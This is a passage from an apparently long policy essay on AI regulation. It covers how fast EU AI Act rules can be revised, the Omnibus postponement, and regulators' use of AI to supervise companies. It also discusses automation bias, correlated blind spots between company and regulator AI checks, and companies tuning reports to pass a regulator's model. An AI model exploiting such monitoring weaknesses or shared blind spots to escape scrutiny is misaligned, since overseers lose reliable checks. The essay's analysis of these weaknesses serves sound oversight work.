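Suppose a city stops training welfare officials to decide claims without AI, and each year 8% of the remaining officials who know how to do so leave. Suppose also that the city can return to human decisions only while at least half of the original group remains. After *t* years, the share remaining is 0.92^*t*, which drops below half after about 8.3 years. The time needed to notice the problem comes from the earlier example of 400 welfare offices, where a decline could be detected after two years in the pooled figures but only after about 15 years in a single office's figures.

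| Case | Noticing | Agreeing, adopting and applying | Total | Trained officials left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled figures, speed of the AI Act | 2 years | 6.6 years | 8.6 years | 49% |
| Pooled figures, speed of the Omnibus and two years to prepare | 2 years | 2.7 years | 4.7 years | 68% |
| One office's figures, speed of the Omnibus and two years to prepare | 15 years | 2.7 years | 17.7 years | 23% |

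If the correction takes as long to pass as the AI Act did, it arrives a few months too late. Faster legislation solves this problem if offices pool their figures, but barely helps if each office has to notice the decline alone. For slow social effects, spending on measurement may therefore save more time than speeding up parliamentary procedure. Legislators could also require cities to keep training some officials. This would slow the decline and give everyone more time to learn, even if nobody yet knew the best rule for using the software.

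### Revising some rules faster than others

One remedy is to put the most stable parts of a rule in legislation and the details in documents that are easier to change. EU law on AI already has such layers, with delegated acts, standards, codes and guidance below the AI Act.

A contested delegated act could take about as long as the Omnibus did, because the Commission needs time to draft it and Parliament and the Council can then take up to six months to consider it. It would still be much faster than an ordinary law. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts at any time, which gives elected politicians some control over how the Commission uses it.

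Guidance is quicker to revise than legislation because nobody has to vote on it, but looser requirements can make results harder to compare. The original Act required the Commission to prescribe a common template for providers' plans to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, replaced this power with a duty to publish guidance containing a voluntary template by September 2027. Legislators made the change so that providers could fit monitoring to their own organisation. But if two providers of welfare software record different things, an authority will struggle to tell which provider's customers have stopped checking the software's proposals.

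Delays in one layer of rules can also delay another. Technical standards were supposed to be the flexible part of the AI Act, yet their late arrival became a main reason for postponing the law. The Commission could have written temporary specifications, or the Act could have included a simple set of requirements that applied until the standards were ready. Neither would have been as good as a finished standard, but either would have given companies something to follow and regulators results to study.

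### Triggers and expiry dates

A fixed review date may come long after a problem appears. Regulators could instead agree in advance which events or figures would make them act. Xavier proposes such "if-then" triggers for public bodies, under which certain incidents or new capabilities would automatically lead to stricter access controls or an independent review.

Under the Commission's Omnibus proposal, the availability of standards or other support would have triggered the high-risk duties, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest start dates (EPRS, 2026). The EU's data-protection bodies questioned whether a movable deadline would undermine legal certainty, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament preferred fixed dates, and these became law. The change gave companies a date to plan for, but the duties could no longer begin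 earlier if the standards were ready sooner.

Triggers seem better suited to starting a review than to deciding when thousands of companies must comply. For example, a law could require a review within three months if, in a national sample, officials changed fewer than 5% of an AI system's proposals, while officials who decided the same cases without the system disagreed with 9% of its proposals. The reviewers would have to publish their findings and say whether the rule should change.

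Offices would game a threshold just as they would a target, so the figure should come from an independent sample rather than their own reports. A slow decline could also stay just short of the threshold for years. Triggers catch only the effects that somebody anticipated, so they can't replace regular reviews such as those in the AI Act.

Expiry dates also force a decision, because a rule or power ends unless someone renews it. The AI Act sets only a weak expiry date on the Commission's delegated powers, which renew automatically after five years unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must report on these powers at least nine months before the five-year period ends, but a busy parliament could easily let them continue without much discussion.

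With a stricter expiry date, inaction hurts one side, and which side depends on what expires. If a protection for workers ended after five years, its opponents would only have to delay the negotiations, whereas supporters of an expiring exemption for employers would have to show why they still needed it. For effects that may be hard to reverse, expiry dates are therefore safer on exemptions and postponements than on protections. Legislators can still extend them, though. The Omnibus moved one deadline just before it arrived, and legislators could do the same again before December 2027.

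### A faster procedure can also weaken rules

The Omnibus mainly postponed duties. Legislators took eight months to delay the rules for listed high-risk uses by 16 months and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year.

Its supporters had practical reasons. A company has trouble showing that its product meets a requirement before the relevant standard exists, and a national authority cannot carry out inspections until it has been appointed. Legislators wrote in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 that these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that they wanted to ease the burden without reducing protection. The European Commission estimated that its proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* also describes the law as a way to increase legal certainty, apply the rules more evenly across the EU and make Europe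 more competitive.

Critics replied that the Commission should have supplied guidance and staff instead of reopening the law. EDRi and its partners argued that the delay leaves people without important protections while employers, schools and police forces adopt more AI. The data-protection bodies also warned about postponing duties while AI was changing so quickly, according to eucrim's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*. They suggested keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency.

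The dispute was also about procedure. The European Commission did not prepare a full impact assessment because, it said, the amendments were "technical in nature" and left no meaningful alternatives. This is hard to accept for the postponement, since keeping the original dates for some uses was an obvious alternative. The Commission did consult widely, and received 513 responses to its final call for evidence. But ECNL's *AI Omnibus* points out that the AI Act's Advisory Forum, meant to bring in outside views, did not yet exist when the Commission prepared the proposal. EDRi warned that any future majority could use the same shortcut to weaken other laws. That majority could also use it to strengthen them, but the critics are right that speed leaves opponents and researchers less time to find mistakes.

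The Omnibus did strengthen the Act in one important respect, by banning AI systems that create sexual images without consent. The Commission's proposal contained no new ban. Legislators added this one after a scandal over sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Parliament approved the final law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus.

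AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* objects that the Act already had a procedure for reviewing banned practices. Using it would probably have taken longer, because a review can only recommend a new ban, which legislators must then pass. In this case, acting quickly helped people who were already being harmed. But the harm was unusually easy to recognise, because the victims were identifiable and the images shocked the public. Officials who gradually stop making their own decisions are unlikely to cause a similar scandal.

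The postponement was also a response to experience, but only the experience of preparing for the duties. Nobody could yet know whether the duties protected people, and the delay means that regulators will find out later. For instance, deployers need not complete fundamental rights impact assessments until December 2027. *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026) reports that the Commission has also put off the public register of high-risk AI systems until the second half of 2027. A provider that decides its system in a high-risk area is exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it, but since the Omnibus, the provider no longer has to enter its reasons or the countries where it sells the system. Outsiders will therefore find it harder to spot a pattern of doubtful exemptions.

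Legislators could have used the extra 16 months to gather evidence, for example by asking a sample of employers and public offices to report how often staff changed an AI system's proposals, with no penalty for poor results. By December 2027, regulators would have had a baseline from before the duties began, and could have measured whether the duties made any difference.

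## Can regulators use AI without weakening their own oversight?

AI could help regulators notice problems sooner, because it can summarise in minutes a report that takes an official days to read. Regulators use software called supervisory technology, or suptech, to collect and analyse information about the companies they supervise. Suptech can find problems that officials would otherwise miss, but it weakens oversight if it misses the same problems as the companies' own software and officials stop checking its results.

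### What supervisors use it for

Most of the evidence comes from finance, where supervisors receive a lot of data. In Central Banking's *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation*, 21 of 33 institutions said in 2025 that they used suptech. Nearly all of them used it to collect data and check for mistakes in the data.

Other tools look for unusual patterns. Boeddu, Feyen and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision*, surveyed 27 authorities in emerging and developing economies for the World Bank. One authority has a tool that searches for loans whose expected losses a bank has understated. Another uses AI to find "mule accounts", through which people move illicit money for others.

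Newer tools analyse text. Prenio (2025), in *Starting with the basics*, surveyed 42 financial authorities for the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. One authority receives long annual compliance reports from many payment companies, some as scanned pages and others as slides or tables. Its software extracts the text, summarises it by topic and grades how well each company complies. Supervisors use the results to decide which companies to inspect or penalise. Another authority is developing a tool that estimates how much each director dominates bank board meetings, based on the minutes.

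Adoption figures vary widely because surveys count different things. In early 2025, 12 of the 42 authorities in Prenio's survey were using generative AI for supervision, and another 20 were developing or experimenting with tools. According to Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption*, about three quarters of 35 institutions used some kind of AI in 2026, compared with 24% a year earlier, though the two samples may have differed. Established use is much rarer. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for S&P Global, cite a 2025 survey of 148 supervisors in which only 2% reported sustained use of generative AI. By comparison, 30% of financial companies said they had fully deployed it.

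The reported gains are large but mostly concern time. According to Fernández and colleagues, Italy's stock market regulator, CONSOB, cut the time for an analysis from four hours to ten minutes with a tool that looks for misleading environmental claims in green bond documents. A central bank they interviewed cut a risk review from a week to less than a day. Neither figure measures how many problems the tools missed. Digital Transformation Solutions, which contributed to their article, owns a technology platform for governments, so it has an interest in promoting such tools.

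CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion* cites a study that measured how the use of suptech by Brazil's central bank affected companies. The central bank found inconsistencies in how banks reported their risks. The banks then became less willing to lend to weaker firms, although the central bank had not asked them to. The tool evidently found real problems, but correcting them also unintentionally harmed those firms.

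### AI in the writing of rules

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that US agencies have used AI for years for tasks such as categorising public comments on proposed rules. If 20,000 people write to an agency and most of them copy a campaign group's letter, software can group the copies in minutes. But an unusual letter could be overlooked. A welfare official might explain that a proposed rule would leave 40 seconds for each case, and the software might file this with 300 general complaints about workload. Someone who reads only the totals would never see the explanation.

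The US Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. One participant in a December 2025 demonstration recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department's chief lawyer later told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. A leaked presentation by DOGE, the government efficiency group set up under Elon Musk, had called for using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. Much of ProPublica's account of the plan comes from anonymous staff. Two senior technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort.

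Writing a rule slowly has some value, because a drafter who has to define "a significant change" must think of cases on either side. Staff who only proofread a finished text may never consider those cases. Time saved on the draft could also be lost later if a court overturns the rule. Former federal officials warn that courts may do this to government actions that involved AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The researchers ProPublica consulted were divided, and some thought AI could save time as a closely supervised research assistant.

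### Following one report

Suppose that a company supplies welfare software to 400 offices and must report each year on how well officials oversee it. In 30 of the offices, officials approve almost every proposal in less than a minute, like those in City A. The regulator reads the report, and then officials from other countries compare it with nine similar ones. The times in this table are invented:

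| Step | Without AI | With AI | What people may no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company writes the report | 3 weeks | 1 day | Notice the 30 offices while checking the figures, and ask their managers why they are so fast |
| The regulator reads it | 2 days | 15 minutes | Find the 30 offices in an annex and wonder why the main text leaves them out |
| Peers compare ten reports | 4 weeks | 1 morning | Ask about anything that the summaries omit |

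The company's AI correctly writes that a typical review still takes six minutes, and puts the figures for each office in an annex. The regulator's AI reduces 200 pages to two, keeps the six-minute figure and grades the company as compliant. The peers then read ten summaries that look much the same. They see only a normal figure, whereas the visitors who exposed City A's 40-second reviews could read its files. Nobody outside the 30 offices has learned about the problem, even though every sentence in the report and the summary is true.

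People already use AI both to write and to review some government documents. According to FedScoop's *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*, an adviser at the Department of Transportation said the department used to get about 10 responses when it asked companies for information or proposals and now gets 500. The Defense Department has told bidders that it may use AI to summarise and review their proposals, but that people will make the final decisions. Good writing has also become weaker evidence of competence, and the US immigration enforcement agency has asked companies how it could tell real ability from polished AI text.

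The regulator's AI could have found the 30 offices if an official had asked it to list the offices that differed most from the rest, and it might have done so faster and more reliably than a tired reader. But officials learn which questions to ask partly by reading whole reports.

### When both systems miss the same problem

A second check is most useful when it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose that the company's system misses 10% of the problems in its records and the regulator's system also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of problems pass both:

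0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

If they miss exactly the same problems, 10% pass both, and the second check adds nothing. Real systems would probably fall somewhere in between:

| Share of the company's missed problems that the regulator's system also misses | Problems out of 1,000 that pass both |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent mistakes) | 10 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 100% (identical mistakes) | 100 |

Each system misses 100 of the 1,000 problems in every row, so testing the systems separately would not reveal the difference between rows. The regulator has to test its system on the problems that the company's system missed. The regulator also needs the underlying records, because no system can find a problem in a text that leaves it out.

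Two systems are likely to make the same mistakes if they run on the same model, or on models trained on similar text. A company could also test its draft on the regulator's model and revise it until the summary looked favourable. CGAP warns that when the same suppliers serve supervisors and the companies they supervise, one outage or cyberattack could affect both. Shared mistakes are harder to notice than an outage because both systems appear to be working.

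Suppliers can also influence how agencies test AI. OpenAI and a US national laboratory jointly developed 102 tests for AI tools that draft environmental reviews (Edwards, 2026, *PNNL, OpenAI Partner on DraftNEPABench to Advance Environmental Review Drafting*). The tests are more credible because they come from real reviews by 19 federal agencies, but an agency choosing a tool should still add tests that no supplier helped to write.

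### Why a human reader may not catch the mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without questioning it enough. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues demonstrated it in an experiment published in the journal Radiology in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays on a standard scale and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong.

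| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time. A manager who looked only at the cases with correct suggestions might miss this difference and conclude that experience no longer mattered. Grading an X-ray differs from judging a company's report, so the exact figures would not carry over to regulators, but the pattern is still a reason to worry about officials who have only ever worked with AI.

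*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how two DOGE employees used ChatGPT in 2025 to review grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US agency that funds research and culture. They gave it descriptions of the grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). DOGE adopted the answers wholesale and cancelled more than 1,400 grants. In May 2026, a federal court ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional and refused to let the government blame the chatbot. Automation bias may be only part of the explanation, because the government wanted to cancel such grants anyway.

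Staff at many supervisory authorities are currently reluctant to accept generative AI. Prenio found that persuading them was one of the two main difficulties in using it, along with inaccurate output. Only one authority had a tool that staff needed to complete a task. But this reluctance may fade as the tools improve. An official who has checked 200 summaries without finding a mistake has little reason to read the next report closely, even if its summary is wrong.

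It may also be hard to find out later whether an official read the original. US National Archives guidance exempts AI use for "personal convenience" from record-keeping rules, according to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026). If agencies treat private AI summaries as personal convenience, a reviewer investigating a missed problem might not know that the official used AI.

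### Is a dependent regulator an example of the problem?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep much of their influence because institutions need them. A regulator that could no longer read companies' reports without those companies' models would need its officials less and the companies more, even if no company abused its position. This decline in human influence would be especially worrying because people rely on regulators to correct such declines elsewhere.

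A regulator can use AI without becoming dependent on it, provided its officials could reject the tool's answer, explain why, and carry on if the supplier withdrew it. Some authorities already doubt they could do all of this. Of the 17 African authorities surveyed by Boeddu and colleagues, nine named a lack of expertise to assess suppliers' AI tools among their top five risks. One authority feared that foreign governments could force cloud companies to limit their services. But only 11% of all 27 authorities surveyed used AI for core supervision, so for most of them this dependence is still a future risk.

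AI could also increase human influence through regulation. If an elected parliament passes a rule but the regulator lacks the staff to notice when companies break it, voters have little influence over those companies. An AI tool that helps the regulator enforce the rule gives voters more influence.

### The case for small authorities

Suppose that a small authority receives 300 reports a year, each takes two days to read, and its only specialist works 220 days. The specialist can read at most 110 reports. If they notice 90% of the problems in those reports, they find about a third of all problems:

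0.90 × 110 ÷ 300 = 0.33

An AI system that read all 300 reports would find more problems unless it missed over two thirds of them. If this authority refused to use AI, it would leave most of the evidence unread. Its position may get worse as companies use more AI. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2026) found that companies were deploying advanced AI faster than supervisors could develop the capacity to oversee it. Only 24% of the authorities it surveyed collected data on the industry's use of AI, according to The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*.

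This argument is strong, but it doesn't justify letting AI do all the reading. The system may miss the same kind of problem every year, whereas a specialist who reads different reports each year has a chance of finding any kind. The specialist could spend half the year reading 55 randomly chosen reports in full and the other half investigating what the AI flagged.

Sharing tools would reduce the cost. CGAP reports that 21 central banks in Africa and Asia share one banking supervision application, which will gain AI functions. But if the shared tool couldn't detect a certain kind of problem, that weakness would affect all 21 central banks.

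### Which safeguards would help?

The most useful safeguard is for officials to read a random sample of reports and record the problems they find before they see any AI summary. Someone who has already seen the summary may look only for what it mentions. City C uses the same principle for welfare cases. Officials can also use the sample to estimate how often the AI misses problems. If they find 20 problems and the AI finds only 16 of them, its estimated miss rate is 20%.

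With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. If 20 authorities used the same tool and pooled their results, the sample would grow to 400 problems and the range would narrow to about 16% to 24%. Peer review could therefore help authorities judge their own tools as well as the companies they supervise. They would first have to agree on what counts as a problem.

Authorities should publish these error rates separately for each type of problem. A tool that misses 5% of all problems might still miss most cases in which officials have stopped using their judgement. Companies would also learn from the published rates which problems are least likely to be caught, so authorities might need to delay publishing the most sensitive details.

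If an authority and the company it oversees use tools from different suppliers, the tools are less likely to make the same mistakes, but both may still be built on the same model. The authority should ask which model each tool uses and test how often the tools miss the same problems. A small authority that cannot afford a second tool could instead spend what it has on reading a larger sample. Xavier recommends that public bodies regularly review their dependence on suppliers, and insists that they cannot pass their responsibility on to those suppliers.

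Officials also need to remain able to work without AI. Boeddu and colleagues report a widespread concern among authorities and experts that overreliance on AI could leave supervisors, especially inexperienced ones, unable to do their jobs independently. New recruits could learn to assess reports without AI before they start using it, and experienced staff could assess reports without it for a few weeks each year. This practice makes the authority slower, and budget cuts can easily undo it. The Department of Transportation had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, in the year before it planned to have staff check AI-drafted rules.

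Several authorities told Boeddu and colleagues that supervisors should keep the final say and be able to explain their decisions. On its own, this requirement could become a formality, like the signatures in City A. To check for this, an authority could plant errors in some summaries, as the supervisor did with the proposals in City A and City B, and count how many its officials notice.
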